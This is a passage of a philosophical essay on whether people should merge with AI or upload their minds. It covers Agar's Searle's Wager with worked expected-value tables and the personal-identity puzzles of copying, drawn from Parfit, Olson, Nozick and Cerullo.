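Bostrom also had to show that the person who enjoys this better life would be the same person who chose it. Joe Bloggs might admit that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life, but turning into Haydn would remove everything that makes him Bloggs. Becoming posthuman need not do that. Bostrom thinks a person most clearly survives if she adds abilities without losing old ones, changes gradually, chooses each step freely and can still use the abilities she began with. She should also keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships,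 and the change should fit the story of her life as she understands it.

Growing up is already a change on this scale. An adult has far greater powers than the infant she once was, and nobody thinks growing up was a misfortune for her. Bostrom argues that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would also rule out growing up. This is a good argument for Kurzweil's gradual route, but a weaker one for scan-and-copy, which happens all at once and may leave the original person alive and unchanged.

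### Joining in self-defence

Bostrom's argument leaves people free to decline, but Altman doubts that declining would be safe. He expects humans to build machines smarter than themselves, and he thinks two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. In his view, humans could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, or merge with it, which he called "probably our best-case scenario".

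Elon Musk has long warned that humanity may be a biological bootloader for machine intelligence, and he has promoted Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still worries about AI safety. If humanity can succeed by handing over to machines, people have much less reason to join them in self-defense.

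Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a more careful version of the argument in November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he began by imagining a good future in which the first very powerful AIs care about sentient life and everyone has a high income. He doubted that this would last, because political arrangements wear out and new ones replace them.

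One way to protect people through such changes would be to give each person an AI that does what they ask. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for her interests in politics and writes her a short report, which she reads before telling it to carry on. She is unharmed but "no longer a participant", which Sutskever thinks is precarious. The next time the political system changes, she will depend on decisions she didn't make or understand.

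Sutskever's solution is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". A person would then understand everything the AI understood without needing a report from it, so she would be fully involved in whatever situation the AI was in. He said twice that he did not like this answer.

His worry is more persuasive than Altman's talk of two species because it does not require AI to be hostile. Even obedient AI would be enough to turn people into spectators. However, understanding a decision does not give anyone the power to change it, so the device would also have to carry the person's wishes back to the AI, and the AI would have to act on them.

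### Whether the brain would hold the hybrid back

Speed is also a problem. If an AI has to wait for a biological brain to take in each step, the pair will lose to an AI with no human attached. A machine that works a thousand times faster than a person would do 100 hours of human work in six minutes.

| Share of the work left to the brain | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| All of it | 100 hours |
| 10% | about 10 hours |
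| 1% | about 66 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 12 minutes |
| None | 6 minutes |

A hybrid whose human brain still does a tenth of the work is ten times faster than an ordinary human but a hundred times slower than its machine rival. That speed would give it little protection in a race for money or power. Minds that can copy themselves would have a further advantage over anyone who depends on a single brain.

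One reply draws on Kurzweil's prediction that the non-biological part will predominate. If the brain does only a thousandth of the work, the hybrid takes 12 minutes and the machine takes 6, which might be close enough. But the hybrid keeps up only because the brain does almost none of the work. Whether the human herself has kept up then depends on whether the machine part is really her or a separate AI connected to her.

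A better reply is that the hybrid may not need to outcompete faster rivals. Company directors oversee staff who know far more than they do about the details, and she could likewise leave the details to the machine and use her brain for important decisions. This would work only if something stopped those rivals from displacing her. Sutskever said it would help if someone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he did not know how. Altman called for worldwide coordination. Joining with machines could keep people involved if such limits existed, but otherwise it would probably only delay their defeat.

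### What the companies are building

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), he is a co-founder in a personal capacity, and the company's mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

Merge's founders want to reach far more of the brain than current implants do, with less surgery. Electrodes go only a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out detail of about a tenth of a millimetre, although a cube of brain tissue that wide still holds dozens of neurons. The company therefore hopes to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

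Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that most of this technology did not exist in usable form at the launch. The company would not say how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Two of the founders had worked at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that used ultrasound to image patients' brains at much greater depth than electrodes reach. Imaging does not put understanding into a brain, which Sutskever's solution requires. Mikhail Shapiro, one of Merge's scientific founders, said that ultrasound might also alter brain activity and that other researchers were working on this.

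Merge plans to begin with patients. Another founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to "take many years". He says he came to believe such a device is as important as human-level AI, because it would make AI meaningful to people.

In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed when announcing his appointment was a non-working mock-up. For Kurzweil's prediction about the 2030s to come true, this technology or a competitor's would have to go from mice to healthy human customers within thirteen years.

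### Who would be let in

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Émile Torres (2026) thinks most people will never get the chance to merge with AI. Torres argues that the "tech oligarchs" already live in gated communities, build bunkers and dream of leaving for Mars, so they will not let the masses join them in the cloud.

These habits show that some billionaires like to live apart from other people, but those billionaires may still be willing to sell to them. Shapiro says that Merge wants its device to be "usable by as many people as possible". That is only a stated goal, but selling to many people is also how technology companies usually make the most money.

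Kurzweil has answered versions of this objection for years. In Ting and Kurzweil's *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, Joseph Ting, a public health academic, feared that enhanced people would outlive and perhaps exploit everyone else. Kurzweil replied that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, but there were now about six billion phones. Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone* quotes a sharper version of this reply, in which the rich get new technologies first, "at a point in time when they don't work".

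Falling computing prices are a fair answer to the fear that most people will get nothing, although gene therapy and surgery may not get cheaper at the same rate. They do little to address the fear that some people will get far more than others. A billionaire uses one phone at a time, and it is much like everybody else's. But cloud computing comes in any quantity, as VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* points out. Suppose an ordinary customer can afford to rent 1,000 artificial neocortices and Musk can afford a million. If prices halve every year for ten years, the customer will be able to afford about a million and Musk about a billion, still a thousand times as many.

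When VentureBeat's writer raised this problem, Kurzweil answered that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone already has access to the world's knowledge. That is true, but she does not have a billionaire's power. Nobody knows whether the extra neocortices would bring diminishing returns. If they did, the gap in ability would be smaller than the gap in spending.

Torres also asks who will own the computers, a question that remains even if everyone can become a hybrid. A hybrid who stopped paying could lose most of her mind, whereas a phone customer who stops paying loses only her maps and messages.

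The best reply to both problems is political. Bostrom (2005) writes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance humans, want enhancement to be widely available. Governments already pay for schools and vaccines because some people could not afford them otherwise. They could also guarantee everyone a basic level of enhancement and forbid companies to switch it off. They would have to limit what the richest could buy, or the gap between the richest and everyone else would remain. They would need to do all this before the richest customers became clever enough to get around the rules.

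Some people will want to refuse augmentation altogether. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* calls augmentation "likely the only way" to keep up with what AI will unleash, and expects it to come mainly through devices that need no surgery. The author hopes that people will be able to refuse for religious, medical or family reasons, but doubts that markets alone will make this possible. If people need augmentation to keep up, they will be less free to refuse it.

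### Whether human attachments would come along

People who did not join with machines would depend on the goodwill of those who did. Altman wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but joining would not by itself create such a team. As Hibbard warned, humans already belong to one species and do not all care about each other.

Kurzweil offers a different reassurance, that AI is "coming from within humanity". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes his view that once AIs are part of people, "it is we who will be doing those things". This may establish that humans would still be the ones acting, but it doesn't show how kindly they would act. Kurzweil concedes that superpowers could use the technology to control people.

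Bostrom imagines a warmer outcome, in which a person in the early stages of the change feels deeper affection for her loved ones and starts campaigning for political prisoners. At 170 she is always ready to help people who suffer misfortune. She has also stopped spending weekends in the pub with her old friends and found new ones who talk about more important things than football. Bostrom means this as an improvement, and perhaps it is one for her, but her old friends might disagree. Growing up also separates friends, since few adults keep in touch with the ones they had in nursery school.

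Bostrom's imagined posthuman stays kind because he was describing a posthuman life that would be good, and he counted responding well to other people as part of emotional capacity. The example therefore cannot show that real upgraded minds would turn out like her. He thinks that most commitments to particular people could survive the change, which is plausible, but people who could still keep their commitments may stop wanting to.

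The interview with Sutskever contains better evidence for lasting attachment, though he was discussing evolution rather than hybrids. He observed that humans very reliably care about their social standing, and that even people with severe mental and emotional problems tend to. A motive that persists through such problems might also survive an upgrade. But wanting other people's good opinion is different from wanting them to do well, and an upgraded mind might care only about the opinion of other upgraded minds.

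Patel suggested, more hopefully, that the human part of a hybrid might keep setting the goals long after the machine part did most of the thinking. The brainstem, an old and simple part of the brain, seems to set goals that the far cleverer cortex then works out how to achieve. A mother who joined with a machine would then still want her children to be safe, and would be much better at keeping them safe.

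This is the best reason to expect a mind that begins human to keep its human attachments. Such a mind would also keep the rest of what evolution supplied, including rivalry and the desire for status. Evolved desires may also misguide it in new surroundings, as hunger, Sutskever's own example, misguides people where food is plentiful. He also admits that he knows of no good explanation for how evolution gave the brain its social desires. Until there is one, engineers who connect a brain to a much larger machine will not know which connections to leave alone.

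## The view that it is irrational to upload

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that a prudent person might turn down the future Kurzweil describes even if she thought he was probably right about it. Agar says that nobody can rule out that uploading kills people, and that the possible gain is too small to justify the risk.

He has no objection to most implants. He expects people to replace outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but to stop before reaching the parts that matter for conscious thought. He uses "uploading" to mean the point at which circuits take over from the brain as the main thing running a person's mind. That could happen in a single scan or late in a series of small replacements.

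Somebody offered the procedure has two options, and the world might be either of two ways:

| | The machine is a conscious continuation of you | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | You live, with the enhancements a living brain can take, but miss the bigger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and have avoided death |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and a machine has taken your place |

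Agar calls this Searle's Wager and models it on Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God however unlikely God's existence seems, because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists, and any nonzero chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so his argument also depends on the odds and on how much better one outcome is than another.

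The right-hand column covers two failures. The machine might have no experiences, or it might be conscious but be somebody else. Agar writes almost entirely about the first, but both are equally bad for a person who wants to go on living. If she thinks the machine has an 80% chance of being conscious, and that a conscious machine would have a 50% chance of being her, she should put her chance of surviving at 40%. The odds may also depend on how the upload is done. Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that it can be rational to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy.

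### Searle's room

Agar takes his doubt about machine consciousness from the American philosopher John Searle, who published a thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass in questions written in Chinese, which look like squiggles to him, and he looks them up in an enormous English rule book that tells him which squiggles to send back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the replies.

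Searle concluded that computers do not understand anything either, because they only follow rules for handling symbols. He later connected understanding with consciousness, as *A Concise Account of Information as Meaning Ascribed to Symbols* explains, and held that a computer could at best simulate a mind without duplicating one.

Agar compares this to a computer model of a volcano, which never erupts. But some simulations are the real thing, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. A reader of *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, objected that "While simulated lava won't burn you, simulated thoughts can still outsmart you." That is true of intelligence, but philosophers disagree about experience. Functionalists think experience is like arithmetic, which any suitable machine can really do, while Searle thinks it is more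 like lava, which a computer can only simulate.

Agar's argument requires only that Searle might be right. He suspects that many philosophers of mind think Searle is wrong, but asks them to be modest about this, because people who know the same arguments and have no financial or ideological motive have reached the opposite conclusion. Even Kurzweil accepts that science cannot entirely settle questions about consciousness. Someone who confidently argues in a seminar that computers can think should therefore allow perhaps a 20% chance that they cannot.

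*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, reports that researchers still do not agree on the minimum conditions sufficient for consciousness. A figure of 20% is a guess, but a figure near zero is hard to defend.

Agar's other reason for doubt is less convincing. He notes that the brain's fastest work, such as judging the flight of a tennis ball, is unconscious, so he wonders whether a mind running a million times faster would have any thoughts long enough to be conscious. But the tennis calculation is fast compared with the rest of the same brain. If an emulation speeds everything up equally, each thought takes the same time relative to the others as before. Agar's doubt would be justified only if a thought must last some minimum time to be conscious, however fast the rest of the mind runs, and he offers no evidence for this.

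### Why a 20% doubt is not enough

Suppose a woman can expect 40 good years if she stays in her own brain, 1,000 if she uploads and it works, and none if she uploads and it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, uploading gives her 1,000 × *p* years on average, which is more than 40 when *p* is above 4%. At 80%, Agar's own example, the average is 800 years. She could therefore think that Searle was very probably right and still have good reason to upload.

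Uploading has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, is greater than the value of staying biological. If the chance of success is 80%, success has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as staying. As Danaher noted in *Should we Upload Our Minds?*, the answer depends on this comparison, and Agar gives no figures for it. To deny that uploading has the higher expected value, Agar must show that successful uploading would be hardly any better than staying.

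The calculation also treats the chance of success and its benefits as independent. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman and the usual reason for thinking it possible depend on opposite views of personal identity.

### Medicine that arrives first

Agar first argues that medicine could make staying biological much more valuable. Like Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expects medicine to start extending people's lives faster than they age, and he thinks people who keep up with the treatments might live for a thousand years. Agar thinks this is likely to happen before uploading, which would require a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant into computation. A person who refused to upload would then be choosing a very long life over a risky one.

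The order is plausible, because the typical neuroscientist in the 2024 survey thought human emulation was about a century away. With life extension available, the sums look very different:

| Situation | Staying | Successful uploading | Uploading wins if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life extension | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Life extension, uploading ten times better | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
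| Life extension, uploading a quarter better | 1,000 | 1,250 | 80% |
| Life extension, uploading no better | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller called it "curiously techno-optimistic" to argue against one speculative technology by appealing to another. A LessWrong thread about Agar's paper, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, quotes his review. Danaher replied in the same thread that Agar isn't especially hopeful about life extension and only thinks it is more likely than working uploads.

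Danaher later challenged that defence in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). He pointed out that the order in which the technologies are likely to arrive makes no difference to the person who gets the offer, because by then she will know whether the treatments exist. If they do not, she is in the top row of the table, even though Agar predicted otherwise in 2011.

Even if they exist, they may not put her in the bottom row, because medicine that cures ageing does not protect anyone from a plane crash or a fire. An upload could keep backup copies in several places. If backups preserve the person, they might give an upload ten times the lifespan of someone with perfect health and one body. A 20% doubt would then be far too small to justify refusing to upload.

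### Whether more is much better

Agar's second argument is that uploading would benefit people less than it seems. He notes that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks an enhanced biological life would similarly satisfy most of a person's desires by giving her health, a long life, and the ability to learn foreign languages easily and play better bridge.

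Diminishing value helps his case, but an ordinary amount of it isn't enough. If a life is worth the square root of its length, the break-even chance rises from 4% to 20% in the first row of the table and from 10% to about 32% in the second. Refusing at an 80% chance would be justified only if ten times as many years were worth at most a quarter more.

Agar thinks they might be worth that little because people have few desires that only radical enhancement could satisfy. He says that desires move people to act, and no one can do much now to become a vast machine intelligence. But people often badly want things they can do nothing about, such as seeing a dead parent again.

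Agar has a better reason to think that radical enhancement may be worth little, or even be worse than staying human. A much greater mind might still be able to protect its children but no longer want to. He suspects that most parents would find that as chilling as being unable to protect them. A mother who believed this might happen to her would not count her survival as a machine as a success, however long it lasted.

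However, this is an objection to becoming far more intelligent, and a person could upload and keep her ordinary intelligence. Danaher asks whether such a life would differ much from a long biological one. It would differ in one respect, because an uploaded person would have backups. Agar has therefore given good reasons to think that the benefit of uploading is smaller than Kurzweil supposes, but he has not shown that it is small enough for a 20% doubt to make uploading irrational.

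### Levy's reply

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy attacked an earlier version of the argument, from Agar's book *Humanity's End*. Agar had written that nobody should treat the probability of Searle being right as zero, and that this "is all that the Wager requires". Levy answered that a rule against doing anything that might be fatal would forbid almost everything. Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology think tank, gives crossing the road as an example. The rule would also forbid the implants Agar recommends, because he could be wrong that surgeons can replace one part of the brain without extinguishing consciousness.

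Agar conceded the point in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), but argued that the risk is high enough to matter. In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, Danaher describes a test that Agar proposed. An all-knowing being offers you a bet on your philosophical beliefs, in which you win a small sum of money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it.

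Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager in a more general form. It also makes the prize tiny. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-five risk of death for £50, but patients accept dangerous surgery when it offers them many more years of life.

Levy's other main objection is that Agar is inconsistent about who is making the choice. Agar describes the risk for a person with a thousand years to lose, but plays down the reward by imagining someone like us, to whom a few modest enhancements sound wonderful. According to a second IEET post, Levy compares the choice to a gamble. Most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multi-millionaire might prefer the gamble. People who already had long, enhanced lives might likewise want the bigger prize.

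Levy is right that Agar should stick to one chooser, but the comparison with a multi-millionaire makes uploading look safer than it is, because the multi-millionaire keeps his fortune if he loses, while the uploader stakes everything she has. A man with £10 million might sensibly refuse to bet all of it on an 80% chance of £100 million, because losing would ruin him and winning would change his life much less. Having many years left makes people want more, but it also means they have more to lose by uploading.

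Levy also compared funding uploading research now to learning bridge in your fifties in case you enjoy it in retirement. Agar replied that the bridge learner can picture the life he is preparing for, whereas a vast machine intellect might lose its individuality altogether. He has a point, but people often have to choose without knowing what the result will feel like. 佐藤 and 太田 (2024), in *マインド・アップローディングを選ぶことは合理的か*, argue that a rational decision is still possible even if uploading is a transformative experience, one that people cannot fully understand beforehand and that may change what they want.

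### Other risks

If Agar can count a risk that nobody can detect, his opponents may be able to invent an undetectable risk of not uploading. A commenter in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* suggested that minds in living brains might silently go out of existence every few hours unless their owners upload. This risk would cancel out Agar's only if the two were equally likely, and another commenter doubted that they were. Informed people have argued for decades that computation may not produce experience, while nobody has given a reason to think that staying in a brain ends experience.

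The same thread describes a more serious risk, which exists only if uploading works. Someone could steal a conscious upload, copy it and torture the copies for what felt to them like ages. Agar's table omits outcomes worse than death. If successful uploading offered a 99% chance of 1,000 good years and a 1% chance of 100,000 terrible ones, its expected value would be slightly below zero, even for someone certain that machines can be conscious. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a person considering uploading should ask who would control the computers, as well as whether Searle was right to doubt machine consciousness.

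### People with little to lose

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb imagines a terminally ill patient who is offered uploading on the last day of her life. The argument against uploading is weakest for people who are close to death. For someone with six good months left and 1,000 years to gain, the break-even chance is 0.05%, or about 2% if the value of a life grows with the square root of its length. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people in this position, but he thinks few will be in it because medicine will be able to save them.

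Such a patient might not even have to give up the six months. If technicians could preserve and scan her brain after she died, she could try uploading without losing anything. A comment in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* compares this to cryonics, in which people pay to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that someone will revive them.

A woman in the early stages of dementia has a harder choice. In *Intelligence Unbound*, edited by Blackford and Broderick (2014), Broderick suggests that disease may destroy too many brain cells for a later scan to work, so an earlier scan might be more reliable. If she waits for a natural death, there may be little of her left to copy, but if she uploads now, she risks perhaps five good years. Counting only expected years, she would break even with a 0.5% chance of gaining 1,000 years, although she may reasonably give five years with her family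 far more weight than their length alone would.

### What the first uploads could tell the rest

Agar expects many people to upload even if it is irrational, so later customers could learn a lot about how well the uploading was done by watching what happened to them. For example, if early uploads forgot their children's names, others would know to wait.

Agar's doubt, taken from Searle, would be much harder to remove. Kurzweil expects uploads to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who denies that they are conscious. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same behaviour from a machine with no experiences. An upload that answers questions as the original person would have will say that it is conscious, because the original would have said so.

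Suppose a woman is 80% sure that uploads are conscious. If an unconscious upload would be just as certain as a conscious one to insist that it was conscious, hearing any number of uploads insist leaves her at 80%. But if she thinks an unconscious upload would give itself away half the time, one convincing conversation raises her confidence to about 89%. The value of an upload's testimony therefore depends on whether experience has an effect in the brain that an unconscious copy could not imitate. Agar himself later wrote that any reasonable judge should count a certain feat by a machine as evidence "in favor of machines having minds".

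She could not easily settle the question by experimenting on herself either. Agar imagines surgeons replacing only the part of her brain that does arithmetic. She multiplies 5 by 5 and is aware of the answer, 25, but she cannot tell whether the implant thought about the sum or only delivered the result to the parts of her that are still conscious. He compares full replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant compensates for every loss so well that she never notices her mind shrinking.

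The popularity of uploading would be weak evidence that people survive it. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, compares Mary, who believes she can survive through backups, with Bob, who doesn't. Mary makes copies of herself, which behave as though they share her belief and make more copies. Bob eventually dies. After a few centuries, nearly everyone left would say that people survive uploading, whether or not that was true.

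### Who should refuse

The wager is strongest for a healthy person who can count on centuries of biological life, cares mainly about her own survival and already has most of what she wants. Agar could have made more of the fact that she can also wait. If uploading this year killed her, she could not reverse the decision, but if she refuses, she can still upload in fifty years, when scanning will be more reliable and philosophers may know more about consciousness.

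Without life extension, the wager fails for most people who think uploading has a reasonable chance of working. A 40-year-old might still wait because the procedure would probably improve, but each year she waited would use up one of the years she was trying to protect, and by 80 she would have few of them left to lose.

A person may also have reasons to upload that do not depend on surviving. Mandik points out that people care what happens to their children, their work and their species after they die, and might care about an upload in a similar way. A dying woman who was certain that the upload would be someone else would have no selfish reason to create it, but she might still want to leave behind a conscious mind that remembered her life.

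## Whether a copied mind is the same person

The dying woman who is certain that the upload would be somebody else might be wrong. Whether she is depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Scan-and-copy is an especially hard case because the machine would have her memories and character but none of her body. Searle's doubt about whether uploads would be conscious is a separate matter, so we assume from here on that they would be.

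### Parfit's trip to Mars

The English philosopher Derek Parfit told the best-known story about copying people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller steps into a booth on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner records the exact state of every cell in his body and destroys the body in the process. The record travels to Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exact replica of him out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. It seems natural to say that the traveller has gone to Mars.

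A few years later, engineers introduce a scanner that leaves the body intact. The traveller walks out of the booth on Earth and talks over an intercom to his replica on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica tries to console him by promising to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit called this the branch-line case because the life of the man on Earth is like a short side track, while the main line continues through the replica on Mars.

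Few people in the traveller's position would feel much consoled, because a healthy man on Mars who remembers the traveller's life does not seem to save him from dying on Earth. But the machine on Mars built the replica in the same way on both trips. If the replica is not the traveller when the original lives, it is hard to see how it could have been him on the first trip, when the scanner destroyed the original, and if it was not him, he died on that trip.

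The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that Parfit's discussion of the replica also applies to uploading. The replica has a living body like the old one, whereas an upload keeps only the brain's organisation. But if uploads are conscious, the two cases raise nearly the same problem.

### One person and two copies

Suppose a clinic scans Ann, destroys her brain and starts two uploads from the scan, one in London and one in Leeds. An engineer could switch off the Leeds upload while the London one went on talking, so they are two people. Ann cannot be both of them, because if she were the same person as each, they would be the same person as each other. Both inherited her mind in the same way, so neither has a better claim to be her, and it seems to follow that she is neither.

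In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson extends this argument to a single upload. He argues that if Ann is not the London upload when the clinic makes another in Leeds, she would not be the London upload if the clinic had made only that one, because it would have done exactly the same things in London either way.

Something similar happens in nature when an early embryo splits to form identical twins. About one in 200 does, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. The twins are two different individuals, so they cannot both be the embryo they came from. The blog's answer to whether that embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." Nobody needs a firmer answer about an embryo, because it has no plans for its future. Ann does need one, but the main theories of personal identity disagree about what it is.

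### The view that people are animals

Olson himself argues that Ann is an animal, and that a clinic cannot send an animal down a wire. When Ann looks in the mirror, she sees an organism with her height, weight and temperature, and no sign of a second thing that might be the real Ann. That organism was once an embryo, which could not be true of a computer. A scanner can leave the organism unharmed, damage it or destroy it, but cannot turn it into information.

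Olson accepts that an animal can eventually replace all of its matter, but he denies that it can do so all at once. He also thinks that a material thing has to keep itself in existence. Food and medicine can help, but the thing must do some of the work itself. In scan-and-copy, the scanner and the engineers do all of it. Weber trusts gradual replacement more for roughly the same reason.

The main difficulty for this view is brain transplants. If surgeons put Ann's brain into Bea's body, the woman who woke up would know Ann's secrets and ask for Ann's children. Most people would say that Ann had a new body, even though the animal that used to be Ann would still be on the other operating table, without a brain. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person is a brain. This view accounts for the transplant case but does not help anyone who wants to upload, because the brain is also a physical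 object and would stay behind.

Kurzweil has suggested that a person is a pattern, like the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists while the water changes. If this were right, copying would be no problem. The uploads in London and Leeds would be the same person, just as two printed copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book. Olson replies that patterns cannot think, because they cannot change. When somebody moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change but the square pattern does not become round. Ann changes every time she falls asleep, so by this argument she is not a pattern.

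A supporter of uploading could say that a person is more like a game of chess than a book. A game changes as it is played, and players can adjourn it in Paris and finish it in Rome with a different board and pieces. So it seems that some changing things can move without taking any matter with them. But the players could also set up the same position on two boards in Rome and play two different endings, and it would be unclear which ending belonged to the game they started in Paris.

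### Following the mind

People who think that Ann goes wherever her brain goes usually think so because her memories, plans and affections go with it. This is the strongest reason for holding that psychological continuity makes her the same person. To avoid the problem of the two uploads, many philosophers add that a later person is Ann only if that person alone continues her psychology. Ann would then survive if she were uploaded once, but not if she were uploaded twice.

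Olson objects that the condition is arbitrary. The Leeds upload has no effect on the one in London, so it is odd that starting the Leeds upload should stop Ann from surviving. The condition also makes a harmless scan fatal if the clinic uses it to start even one upload. Suppose a scanner reads Ann's brain as gently as an MRI machine. The woman in the scanner and the upload both continue Ann's psychology, so under the condition neither is Ann. Ann has ceased to exist, and the woman who drives home is a new person with false memories. Olson adds that Martians might be secretly scanning him now, in which case he could cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

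He also worries about the difference between a person and a replica. He imagines that two societies own the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both would have to load the scan into the same sort of computer. If this brings Wittgenstein back, the British society would bring him back too, even though it intends to make only a replica.

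The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more flexible rule in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his view, Ann is whichever later person continues her most closely, as long as that person is close enough and there is no tie. He compared this to how people think about groups, such as the Vienna Circle of philosophers. If a few of its members had fled to Istanbul and kept meeting there, they could reasonably have regarded themselves as the Circle in exile, until they heard that more members were still meeting in America.

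Nozick's rule gives the natural answer for both of Parfit's trips. The replica is the traveller when it is the only candidate, but when the original lives, he is the traveller because he is the closer candidate. However, the rule makes Ann's survival depend on events that may have nothing to do with her. If the London upload woke up in pain, whether Ann was in pain would depend on whether a technician across town had remembered to destroy her brain. People accept such dependence for clubs, which have no feelings, but it is much harder to believe about somebody who is suffering. Chalmers notes that some people will find the rule unacceptable for this reason.

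### Surviving twice

Michael Cerullo, who works on brain preservation, thinks that Ann survives as both the London upload and the Leeds upload. Under his theory of branching identity, a person's consciousness continues wherever her psychological structure continues, even in two places. On this view, the uploads are different people from each other from the moment they separate.

One reason to take this seriously is that the story is usually told in a way that favours the original body. In an essay for Carboncopies, Wiley complains that people dismiss the upload's belief that it survived because the person in the old body disagrees. The upload remembers sitting down in the clinic and hoping to wake up in a machine, and it did. It is fair to ask why the other person's view should settle the question. But the upload would have the same memories even if it were a new person, so its belief is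 not good evidence that Ann survived. The woman in the old body also has a brain that never stopped working, which the upload lacks, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

Cerullo still has to answer the logical problem that Ann cannot be strictly identical to two different people. One answer, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that when somebody is going to split, two people share a single body beforehand, just as two bus routes can share a street before they part. Olson thinks that a theory of this kind, in which people stretch through time as roads stretch through space, may be the best defence of uploading.

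This defence has consequences that are hard to accept. The number of people in the waiting room would depend on how many uploads the clinic started that afternoon. The theory also allows very strange objects, such as one made of a man until midnight and his laptop afterwards. Some object would certainly start as Ann and continue as the upload, but that would not settle whether the woman in the waiting room should expect to survive as the upload.

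### Parfit's answer

Parfit accepted that the traveller could not be identical to two replicas, but he denied that this was bad news. Suppose that surgeons could transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that either half would be enough to carry on his mental life. He would survive if only one transplant worked. If both worked, he could not be both of the resulting people, but it would be very strange for him to regard the second success as a disaster, because each half would carry on his mental life as well as it would have alone.

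Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity itself. He thought any reliable cause of relation R would do, including a scanner and a radio signal. On this view, Ann should regard being uploaded twice as about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither upload is strictly her. Parfit also thought the dying traveller should be much more comforted by his replica's promises than he is.

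The argument from the two transplants is persuasive, but it does not support such a cheerful view of the branch-line case. When both transplants succeed, nobody is left behind to die, whereas on the branch line a man remains on Earth with a few days to live. He will not experience anything on Mars, and the replica will never receive the experiences he has after the scan. Parfit could reply that losing a few days of memories is like taking a drug that makes someone forget an evening. That makes the loss look small to the replica, but the man on Earth is afraid of dying.

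Disputes could also arise if a person survived as both the original and the copy. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain is scanned but left intact, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer. Most people would let BioDave keep the house and the friends, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave. If Dave survives equally as both, DigiDave could reasonably ask for half of what Dave had.

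### How the wording changes the answer

All these theories rely on people's intuitions about imaginary cases. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), the English philosopher Bernard Williams showed how unreliable such intuitions can be by describing one procedure in two ways.

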